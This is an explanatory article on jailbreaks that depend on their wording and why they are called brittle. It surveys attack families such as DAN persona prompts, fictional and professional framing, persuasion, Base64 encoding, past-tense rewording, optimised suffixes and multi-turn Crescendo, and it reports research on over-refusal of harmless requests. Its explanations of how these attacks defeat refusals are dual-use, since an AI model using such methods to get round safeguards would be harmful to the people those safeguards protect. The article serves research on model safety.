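# Jailbreaks that depend on specific wording, and why they are considered brittle

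## What is a jailbreak that depends on its wording?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work only with particular wording or in a particular setting. For example, a model refuses a plain request but answers it when it is framed as a scene in a story or the user claims a professional need. Researchers often call these jailbreaks brittle because a small edit, a different model or a later update can make them fail. Whether a brittle jailbreak is also a weak attack depends on which of these changes makes it fail.

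### Refusals and the systems behind them

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JailMeter* that a language model without safety training would answer a malicious question as completely and directly as a harmless one. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further, often using human ratings of its answers, until it declines the kinds of request the developer has ruled out. The tendency to refuse is then part of the same network that generates the answers.

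Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate system that screens prompts, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks exchanges that look harmful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers for cybersecurity alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. As a precaution, it deliberately sets these classifiers to block some harmless requests too. Developers can make safety training or classifiers only so strict before they cause too many false refusals, which are harmless requests that get refused or blocked.

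The model and its safeguards can fail separately. A story that gets the model to answer may still be blocked by a classifier that reads only the answer, so each published result applies to one combination of model and safeguards. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, now usually another language model, decides which answers count as harmful.

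### Prompt, template and technique

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a bakery's chat assistant never to give customers the recipe for the house lemon cake. A customer asks for the recipe, and the assistant refuses. She then asks for a scene from a play in which an old baker teaches an apprentice to make the cake, and the assistant writes it, including the quantity of every ingredient.

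The prompt is the exact text she sent. If she replaces "lemon cake" with a blank, she has a template that she can reuse to ask about the ginger biscuits. The technique is the general idea of asking for guarded information as fiction, which she could also use in any number of other plays, letters or bedtime stories.

Security testers make similar distinctions under other names. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a single technique a primitive, a combination of techniques a composite, and the fully specified text a variant. Its 67 primitives combine into more than 100 million variants. The researchers mostly adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected providers to patch widely circulated texts but the underlying mechanisms to keep working in new ones. This was an assumption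 behind the test's design, not a finding, but it is a common one. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, likewise advises testing several variants of each attack, because one mechanism can take many surface forms and a single text may misrepresent it.

A jailbreak that depends on its wording is one of a very large family of variants. Most of the disagreement about brittleness is over how many of the others stop working when a developer blocks one.

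### What the wording fits

Some wording fits only a single request. The baker's scene suits a request for a recipe but makes little sense around a question about the bakery's wage bill. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, a 2024 attack paper, gives a real example. Its method produces a separate set of prompts for each harmful question, then reuses that set unchanged on several models.

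Some jailbreaks use wording tailored to one model, or one version of it. An attacker can adjust the text based on the model's responses or, if its weights are public, its internal calculations. The resulting text may not work on other models or versions.

A jailbreak's wording can also depend on the conversation around it. An attacker may be able to place text in the standing instructions that govern a chat, in fabricated earlier turns, in the output of a connected tool or in a follow-up message. Timm and colleagues treat each of these as a separate layer of the input. A follow-up that plays on the model's previous answer makes no sense without that answer. Crescendo, a method that Microsoft described in 2024, relies entirely on the conversation, so no single message needs to look like an attack. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, a news explainer of November 2026, it starts with harmless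 questions and steers towards restricted content, sometimes in fewer than ten exchanges.

### The main families

Persona and role-play prompts tell the model to speak as a character who is not bound by the usual rules. They tend to be long and reusable. *DecipherGuard* (2025) classifies the best-known ones as template-based attacks, which it defines as attacks that rely on specific wordings, structures or sequences.

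Fictional and professional framing instead changes the setting of the request, to that of a novel, a training course or a security audit. Anthropic notes that authorised security testing involves many of the same actions as a break-in, but differs in who does the work and with what permission. Professional framing exploits this similarity, because a model that receives only text can check neither. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed conversations in which people tried to break models' restrictions on nine set tasks. Benign framing was the technique that participants most often used on its own, and the only one that succeeded at least once on every task.

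Persuasion gives the model reasons to answer. *JailBound* (2026) lists appeals to authority, reverse psychology and feigned helpfulness as forms of persuasion. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) catalogues tactics from real users' jailbreaks, one of which is to claim that a harmful act serves a good moral cause.

A more laborious approach is to rephrase each request, read the response and try again until the target model complies. The attacker can do this by hand or use a second language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls the results prompt-specific jailbreaks. These attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises them in response to the target's behaviour, whereas the text of a static attack is fixed in advance.

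Machine-optimised strings come from software that searches for text likely to make a model begin its reply by complying. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes two well-known examples. GCG adds a suffix to the request, and AutoDAN evolves whole prompts that still read as coherent language. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) notes that early suffixes looked so unlike ordinary writing that a filter for improbable text could easily catch them. Machine-optimised strings vary in how broadly they work, because an attacker can optimise a string for many requests at once or for only one. A string optimised for one request is about as wording-dependent as a jailbreak can be.

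In practice attackers mix the families. Most of the interactions in *Guarding the Guardrails* carried more than one technique label.

### From "Do Anything Now" to automated attacks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon trading prompts to get round its refusals. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character of that name and repeatedly stated that the character had no rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced the spread of such prompts across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The first DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later.

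Amateurs wrote most of these jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, though 28 refined theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts.

Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and tried them on 390 questions across 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. The jailbreaks account for only part of that success, because the model already answered 41% of the questions without one, and it readily answered those about legal opinions and political lobbying. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with an average one and 100% with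 the best. Five of the prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a fixed text written by hand could work across topics and models.

On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreak prompts' average success rate fell to 10.3%, and the best prompt's fell to 47.7%. The new version also refused simple arithmetic placed inside one of the old prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had made some part of the system react to the prompts themselves rather than to the harmful questions inside them. Rewording made several of the prompts work again. With typos in about a tenth of the words, the best success rate rose to 85.7%, and Shen and colleagues typically needed fewer than ten paraphrases to beat the original score.

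Research papers soon produced more new jailbreak methods than forums did. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, date GCG, AutoDAN and similar automated attacks to the second half of 2023, and cite a dataset of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024. Researchers also continued to study handwritten prompts, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) observed 92 people of varied expertise writing their own.

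The old approach still works. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, DAN-style prompts had the highest success rate of any composite strategy, 31.8%, excluding one task that was unusually easy to break. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran eleven known attacks against eight models with public weights and found role-play and template prompts among the most effective. Overall, the attacks had a modest effect, raising the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest, but do not confirm, that this may be because those models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, much as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused arithmetic.

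### Four senses of "brittle"

"Brittle" covers several kinds of failure, and the bakery's assistant can illustrate all of them with invented numbers.

The first is failure on repetition. The customer sends her baker's scene 20 times, word for word, and gets the recipe 6 times. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Even with a success rate of 30% per try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if the tries are independent.

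Editing a prompt can also make it fail. When the customer changes only "a scene from a play" to "a page from a novel", the successes drop from 6 in 20 to 1 in 20.

The prompt also fails to transfer to targets she didn't write it for. She gets refusals when she replaces the lemon cake with the ginger biscuits, or when she sends the original text to a rival bakery's assistant, which runs on a different model.

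The last sense concerns time. A month later the developer updates the assistant, and the scene that used to work stops working.

A jailbreak can be brittle in one of these senses and robust in another. The best prompts that Shen and colleagues collected transferred well between topics and models but lost most of their effectiveness within a year. A string that someone optimised for one request on one downloaded model might be useless anywhere else but keep working for as long as the attacker keeps that copy of the model. None of the four failures shows that the technique itself has failed, because the customer whose scene no longer works can write a different one.

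### Why attack papers call earlier attacks narrow

Papers that introduce a new attack often describe earlier ones as tied to particular circumstances. *Leveraging the Context* contrasts its prompts with attacks tailored to a target model. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) write that most jailbreak research relies on handcrafted templates, and that large-scale generation remains narrow in scope. A new attack needs some advantage over earlier ones, and generality is an attractive one to claim, so these papers tend to emphasize the lack of generality in previous work.

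Such descriptions can be accurate, since a prompt refined for a single request is specific to it, but some turn out to be wrong or misleading when checked. A handcrafted prompt is not necessarily narrow, as the DAN-era prompts showed on GPT-4. The "universal" prompt set in *Leveraging the Context* is universal only across models, because each harmful question gets its own set. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* stated in October 2025 that no method working without access to a model's internals could produce universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most harmful requests in a domain or across domains) effective on large frontier models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues randomly combined mostly public techniques and found jailbreaks that were universal by their own threshold on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

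The numbers in comparison tables are also suspect because studies measure success differently. Huang and colleagues show that the DAN study counted a success when a judging model found that the response directly answered the question, while the GCG study looked for the absence of stock refusal phrases. The second standard counts a rambling reply as a success even if it never helps, as long as it never refuses. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate language-model safety, lists another common fault, which is mixing attacks that get one try with attacks that get many. The baker's scene, with the same wording, would score 30% with one try and 97% with many.

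## Why can a change of wording turn a refusal into an answer?

A chat model is trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, to follow instructions, and to refuse some requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why rewording can defeat refusals. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's refusal training conflict with the rest of its training. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle kinds of input that its refusal training never covered. Both are hypotheses about training, and researchers have since also looked for causes in the calculations inside models.

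### Competing objectives

In the bakery example, the assistant's training to follow instructions favours writing the scene with the old baker, while its refusal training favours declining. It can't do both, and the customer's phrasing affects which tendency is stronger.

Wei and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt that should intensify this conflict. In the first, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. The model writes the phrase because it has been trained not to refuse harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model's training in next-word prediction then favours continuing with an answer. In the second, the user forbids the expressions that refusals usually contain, which makes other openings more likely.

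Researchers compared each prompt with a control that changed only the key instruction. On 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, GPT-4 answered 22% when told to begin its reply with a cheerful opening, but only 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. It answered 25% under rules against refusal phrases and none when the researchers reversed those rules. Claude v1.3 answered 16% under the same rules and none under the reversed ones, but it also answered none with the cheerful opening.

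The comparisons are evidence that particular instructions make a model answer, although the sample is so small that the gap between 22% and 6% is a difference of five requests. The claim that conflicting goals are the reason is an interpretation. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's models or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. They also expect the conflict to persist in larger models. The training formula for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, includes a penalty for moving too far from the original next-word predictor, so a trade-off exists even during safety training.

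Instructions about the form of an answer can have a similar effect on harmless tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several open models refused more often when the prompt let them answer freely than when it required a definite response. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time under the loosest wording when asked to rate how offensive a text was. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made almost no difference. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a related effect on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where the model must reply with a letter.

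### Safety training that covers too few kinds of input

A model learns from far more varied text in its original training than in its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form that no one trained it to refuse. The bakery's developer might have trained the assistant to refuse hundreds of direct requests for the recipe, but never included a request for a page of the apprentice's notebook.

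Wei and colleagues' clearest example uses Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when both requests and replies were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was more capable, as the hypothesis predicts.

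Even ordinary English can expose such a gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that changing the tense of requests raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 57% with one rewording per request, and to 88% with up to 20. When they added examples of the change to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training, the weakness almost vanished, which fits the idea of a gap in coverage. They guessed that the training data contained few examples in that tense, or that the models treated the reworded requests as more innocent.

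Newer models have had mixed results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured success rates of 84% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, which reason at length before they answer, though many of the answers were less useful to an attacker. OpenAI (2025) published its safety tests of Anthropic's models in August, as part of an exercise in which each company tested the other's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were particularly vulnerable to the same grammatical change. The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance* adds that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better in general, but that errors by the automatic grader exaggerated Claude's weakness. All of these models have since had successors.

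The two proposed causes are hard to separate in practice. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a harmful request disguised as an educational question to illustrate competing objectives, but the disguise could equally work because the safety training contained too few examples of it. The same paper calls the two-cause account "a prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood".

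Training a model against one kind of wording also leaves it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, and even refused a harmless request inside the same role-play text. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other methods got Claude to answer.

### The refusal direction

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

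r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers calculated a direction at every layer and at several positions just after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusal in trials.

When Arditi and colleagues erased this direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal in these models, though Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Erasing it also didn't always work. On a test of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B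 with the direction erased gave harmful answers to 80% without its default system prompt, but to only 23% with it.

In a further experiment, Arditi and colleagues took one machine-optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and appended it to 128 harmful requests. This weakened the refusal direction to about its level for harmless requests, whereas a random suffix of the same length left it strong. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction now drew mainly on the suffix instead of the request. This is direct evidence that added text can weaken a refusal signal, but it comes from a single suffix on a small model.

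Later work found more than one direction linked to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request was too vague. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of a request group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the formatting markers that follow it group by whether the model will refuse. Leaving out those markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 8B, and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 7B. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that a model's activations may therefore still mark a request as harmful even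 when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. On this account, the assistant can still recognize that the recipe is secret, and the baker's scene only has to weaken the link between that information and a refusal.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared statements that a model refused with versions that first put the same claim as a question and then affirmed it. In 13 cases, the model did not refuse the second version. Restoring the remaining difference in activations brought the refusal back in 12 of them. The researchers selected these cases because they showed this mismatch, so the result demonstrates a cause but does not indicate how common it is.

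### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B replied to 330 harmful instructions. The base versions had no safety training. Nearly all the replies from the chat versions began with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

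Much of a model's safety depends on opening its reply with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 69% of the test instructions, and the base version of Gemma to 85%. When researchers started each reply with a short apology and refusal and let the base model continue, the rates fell to 2% and 1%. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, so even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal.

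To find where safety training had changed the models, the researchers gave the chat and base versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions one token at a time. If p(w) is the probability that the chat version gives to the next token w, and q(w) the probability from the base version, the gap between them is

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

summed over all possible next tokens. D is zero where the two versions agree completely. It was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller after that, so safety training had barely altered how either model would continue a harmful answer already under way. When the researchers supplied the first several tokens of such an answer themselves, the chat versions' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

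Qi and colleagues trace this to how models are trained. People who write example replies don't usually begin to help and then refuse halfway through. In training from ratings, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the half-finished harmful answers it would be penalized for.

If refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the reply, a reworded prompt only has to change those words. That would explain why Wei and colleagues' cheerful phrase worked. It might also explain why the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on another, since a random choice of first word could determine the rest of the reply. These are inferences, because the main experiments altered the replies and not the requests.

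Newer studies suggest that the weakness isn't permanent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but they appear mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged training, which made three models less likely to continue harmful text well past the opening.

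### Do different attacks work in the same way?

If every jailbreak suppressed the same internal signal, a detector trained on some attacks should recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, though 35 times 300 is 10,500. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The median success rate was between 2% and 26%, depending on the model, while the best method exceeded 90% on Mistral's model.

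The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether the attempt would succeed. Guessing would be right half the time. On attack methods included in their training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. On methods left out of training, accuracy averaged less than 70% in most cases and often fell below chance. The exception was Mistral's model, which had no specific safety training.

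Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter the models' activations. The strongest alterations in one direction raised average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, and the strongest in the other direction cut it to 5%. What the probes detect therefore influences the models' behaviour.

Their conclusion that different attacks exploit different features is less certain. They acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature. The probes also had to predict whether the model would answer successfully, not just whether it would refuse. An encoded request can fail because the model refuses it or because a small model can't decode it, and those failures may be quite different internally. Still, the results are evidence against reading Arditi and colleagues as showing that one signal at the end of the prompt accounts for every jailbreak.

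### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Sensitivity to wording also leads models to refuse harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill time at an airport. Llama 2 70B, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Of 25 questions that used violent words about something safe, such as a sport or a video game, Llama 2 fully refused 24, usually while acknowledging the safe setting.

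Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the models had learned to overreact to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. In one, researchers trained models with a stock refusal phrase that appeared only when the request contained a chosen keyword. Across the experiments, both the uniformity of the refusals and their link to particular words affected how often the models refused harmless requests.

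Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ten public sets of prompts. The models scored close to the maximum on the older sets that test for false refusals, which are refusals of harmless prompts. Models still make many errors on newer tests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety on harmful prompts but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. Across all the models in that test, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

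Wording can determine whether a request is refused even when the subject doesn't sound dangerous. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several phrasings of requests for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other services. Requests for a list were never refused, but requests phrased in terms of advice or trust were refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

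### Does sensitivity to wording make an attack fragile?

If a small edit to a prompt turns a refusal into an answer, reversing that edit must turn the answer back into a refusal. But this doesn't show how many other edits would also break the jailbreak, so the sensitivity to wording that makes a jailbreak possible isn't enough to show that it is fragile.

Suppose the customer writes 100 versions of her request and the bakery's assistant answers ten. If those ten have nothing in common, a random change to one of them will probably produce a refusal. If all ten are letters from a grandmother, and the assistant answers nearly any such letter, she can change the names, the weather and the kitchen and will probably still get an answer. The assistant is sensitive to wording in both cases, but her jailbreak is fragile only in the first.

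Some real attacks are of the second kind. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a machine reword each request once and reached a 57% success rate on GPT-4o, so the grammatical form mattered much more than the exact text. Wei and colleagues' strongest combination of methods worked on GPT-4 for 94% of the original 32 requests and 93% of 317 others they hadn't used to design it. Machine-optimised strings may be closer to the first kind. The random suffixes in Arditi and colleagues' experiment had little effect, which suggests that working strings are rare, though a rare string could still survive small edits.

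*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measured inconsistency by giving models paraphrases of harmless requests. Contradictory decisions were sometimes spread widely and sometimes clustered around particular meanings. Models that refused more often weren't always less consistent. A model's overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how easily rewording a request will change its decision.

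Some effects of context also survive rewording. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), telling small models that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court made them refuse more often, the opposite of what an attacker using a professional framing would want. The effect persisted when the researchers paraphrased the claim. A Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer text and 12 with the other. The models seem to have reacted more to the claim of authority than to its phrasing.

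A rewording can also change what the user is asking for. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models answered 263 of them. An assistant that has to keep a lemon cake recipe secret can still properly explain why the cake rises, and counting that explanation as a jailbreak would overstate the effect of wording.

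When a jailbreak fails on another model, the cause is different. Each model has its own boundary between what it answers and what it refuses. In Wei and colleagues' tests, one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3. Jordan found that the same kind of context can push models in opposite directions. He asked nine models for mildly contentious opinions about institutions, sometimes after they had refused a more extreme version of the same question. The earlier refusal raised Claude Opus 5's rate of answering from 29% to 66% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 25% to 2%.

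## How easily does a wording-dependent jailbreak stop working?

A prompt that has jailbroken a model once often fails when someone resends it unchanged. Edits can also make it fail, although some parts of a prompt matter much more than others. Widely shared prompts tend to become less effective as developers update their models, but some have kept working after updates. Even a prompt with a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

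### Repeating the same prompt

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took text prompts that had each worked once and sent each one another 100 times. The prompts worked again about 30% of the time on average, from 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt's first success is a misleading guide to how often it will work, because people keep the prompts that succeed. If many people try many prompts, some of the ones they share will have worked by luck.

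Some of that luck comes from randomness in how models choose words. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and the figures above are for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, where a model almost always takes the most likely next word, the averages were only a little higher, at 15.0% to 51.7%, but individual prompts tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. For many prompts, a refusal was probably the most likely reply from the start, and the original success was an unlikely result of random sampling.

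In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) generated one to five replies to each request in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and counted a success if any reply looked harmful. The success rate rose with the number of replies, mostly within the first three. They conclude that tests which take only one reply per prompt underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

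That increase was almost guaranteed, since an extra reply can add a success but can't remove one. Its size is uncertain because the researchers tested only four small models and used simple rules to decide which replies were harmful. With three replies per request, they counted only 16 successful outputs from one model and four from another. They also used ordinary test requests instead of jailbreaks already known to work, so the study doesn't show how often a successful jailbreak works again.

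### One success in many tries

If a prompt has the same chance r of working on every try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The term (1 − r)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails. With r = 0.1 and n = 20, it is about 0.12, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.88. A prompt that fails nine times out of ten will therefore probably work at least once if someone sends it 20 times.

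Working on every try is a much harder standard than working once. If a prompt has probability r of working on each independent try, the chance that it works on all n tries is rⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows unless r is close to 1.

| Chance per try | At least one success in 5 tries | At least one success in 20 tries | Success on all 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 88% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
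| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 59% |

A study that counts a prompt as successful if it works at least once in 20 tries would give almost the same score to a prompt that works 30% of the time and one that works 90% of the time. Whether this difference matters depends on what the attacker wants. The bakery customer needs the lemon cake recipe only once, but someone who wanted to use the assistant to run a website that answers recipe questions all day would need a prompt that nearly always worked.

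The formula can mislead if r is an average over different requests. Suppose the assistant is meant to withhold ten recipes, and a prompt has a 20% chance of getting each of five of them but no chance of getting the others. The average chance is 10%, so the formula predicts that 20 tries per recipe will yield 88% of the recipes. The real figure is about 49%, because repeating the prompt never yields the other five.

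Real requests also differ in how easy they are to jailbreak. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test of GPT-4o, the success rate was 57% with one rewording and 88% with 20. If every request had been equally easy, the rate with 20 would have been almost 100%.

This unevenness could also explain why Luo and Gowda saw the gains slow so soon. If every request had a 10% chance of succeeding on each reply, the success rate after one to five replies would be 10%, 19%, 27%, 34% and 41%, so the gains would barely slow. An early slowdown suggests that a few requests succeed easily and most hardly ever do. Still, five replies are too few to show where the rise ends. When Hughes and colleagues tried altered versions of each request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 versions and 78% after 10,000.

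Several refusals in a row are weak evidence that a jailbreak has stopped working. A prompt that works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

### Changing part of a prompt

*JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding which parts of a jailbreak make it work. The tool sorts the sentences of a prompt into eight kinds, such as scene-setting, descriptions of a persona and rules about the reply. It then deletes one part, rephrases it or replaces it with a part of another kind, and shows how often each new version works.

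A doctoral student in machine-learning security, who had helped the team design the tool, tried it on GPT-3.5. He ran each combination of question and template three times, and nearly half of the attempts succeeded. In one strong role-play template, deleting or replacing the persona description reduced success far more than changing any other part, and he saw much the same in several other templates. When he rewrote the description in a weak template, more than half of the attempts with the new version worked.

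This is a case study by one person, and Feng and colleagues don't give the size of the reductions. Persona descriptions made up 208 of the 530 sentences in the role-play prompts they analysed, so deleting one usually removes more text than deleting, say, a reminder to stay in character. They also point out that deletion can leave a prompt incoherent. Neither problem explains why a new description made a weak template stronger. The persona probably matters a great deal in these templates, but the study can't show how much.

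The names of famous personas had the opposite effect. Most prompts containing "DAN" got full refusals, which Feng and colleagues attributed to training against that strategy. After such training, wording that once helped a jailbreak work can cause a model to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues' cheerful opening is another short instruction that accounts for much of a prompt's effect, but some jailbreaks don't seem to have such a part. Hughes and colleagues compared their successful text prompts with the failures and found no pattern that separated them. They also asked the models to describe both groups, and the descriptions revealed no difference either. These findings, along with the low success rate when prompts were repeated, suggest that many of the successful prompts worked largely by chance.

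When a researcher reports that a small edit broke a jailbreak, the original prompt may have worked only by chance and might have failed without the edit. If a prompt works 30% of the time, a single failure after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit broke it, because the original would also have failed on 70% of tries. A role-play prompt, by contrast, might keep working through dozens of changes to its minor details and fail only when the persona is removed.

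Even 20 tries of each version may not be enough to show that an edit made a difference. In the bakery example, the customer's original scene worked six times in 20, and the version with "a page from a novel" worked once. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 9% of tests with seven successes in total.

Edits can also make a jailbreak stronger, as Shen and colleagues found when they added typos to old prompts. An edit changes wording that someone selected because it worked, but it may also make the prompt less similar to those the developer trained the model to refuse.

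### How long public prompts last

Shen and colleagues' comparison of the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 is the clearest record of public jailbreak prompts becoming less effective over time. Because they compared only two versions, they couldn't tell whether this happened gradually or after a single update.

The best prompt still worked on nearly half of the questions on the November version, which is the most direct evidence that a public prompt can keep working after an update with its exact wording unchanged. That result may overstate how well the prompt survived, because the March version had answered many of the same questions without any jailbreak. If the November version also answered the milder questions without one, many of the prompt's successes may have had little to do with its wording.

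Timm and colleagues assumed in 2026 that providers still patch widely shared prompts, but they didn't test the originals alongside their adapted versions to check. They did find that results changed unevenly across subjects between two versions of xAI's Grok. Prompts that experts had assembled from known techniques included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. For chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A prompt that stops working in one subject after an update may therefore still work in another.

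Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, tested widely known attacks on 39 models with public weights. They gave each model 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, then applied every attack tactic to every prompt and tested the model again. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows that 29 models dropped one grade under attack, six dropped two and four kept the same grade. MLCommons reports that those four also had lower safety scores under attack.

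The tactics varied widely in their effect, which the average does not show. All but one reduced at least one model's share of safe answers by more than 30 percentage points, while the weakest had a negligible effect overall. The benchmark weights all tactics equally, so adding several weak ones would make the same models look more resistant. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on which tactics they include.

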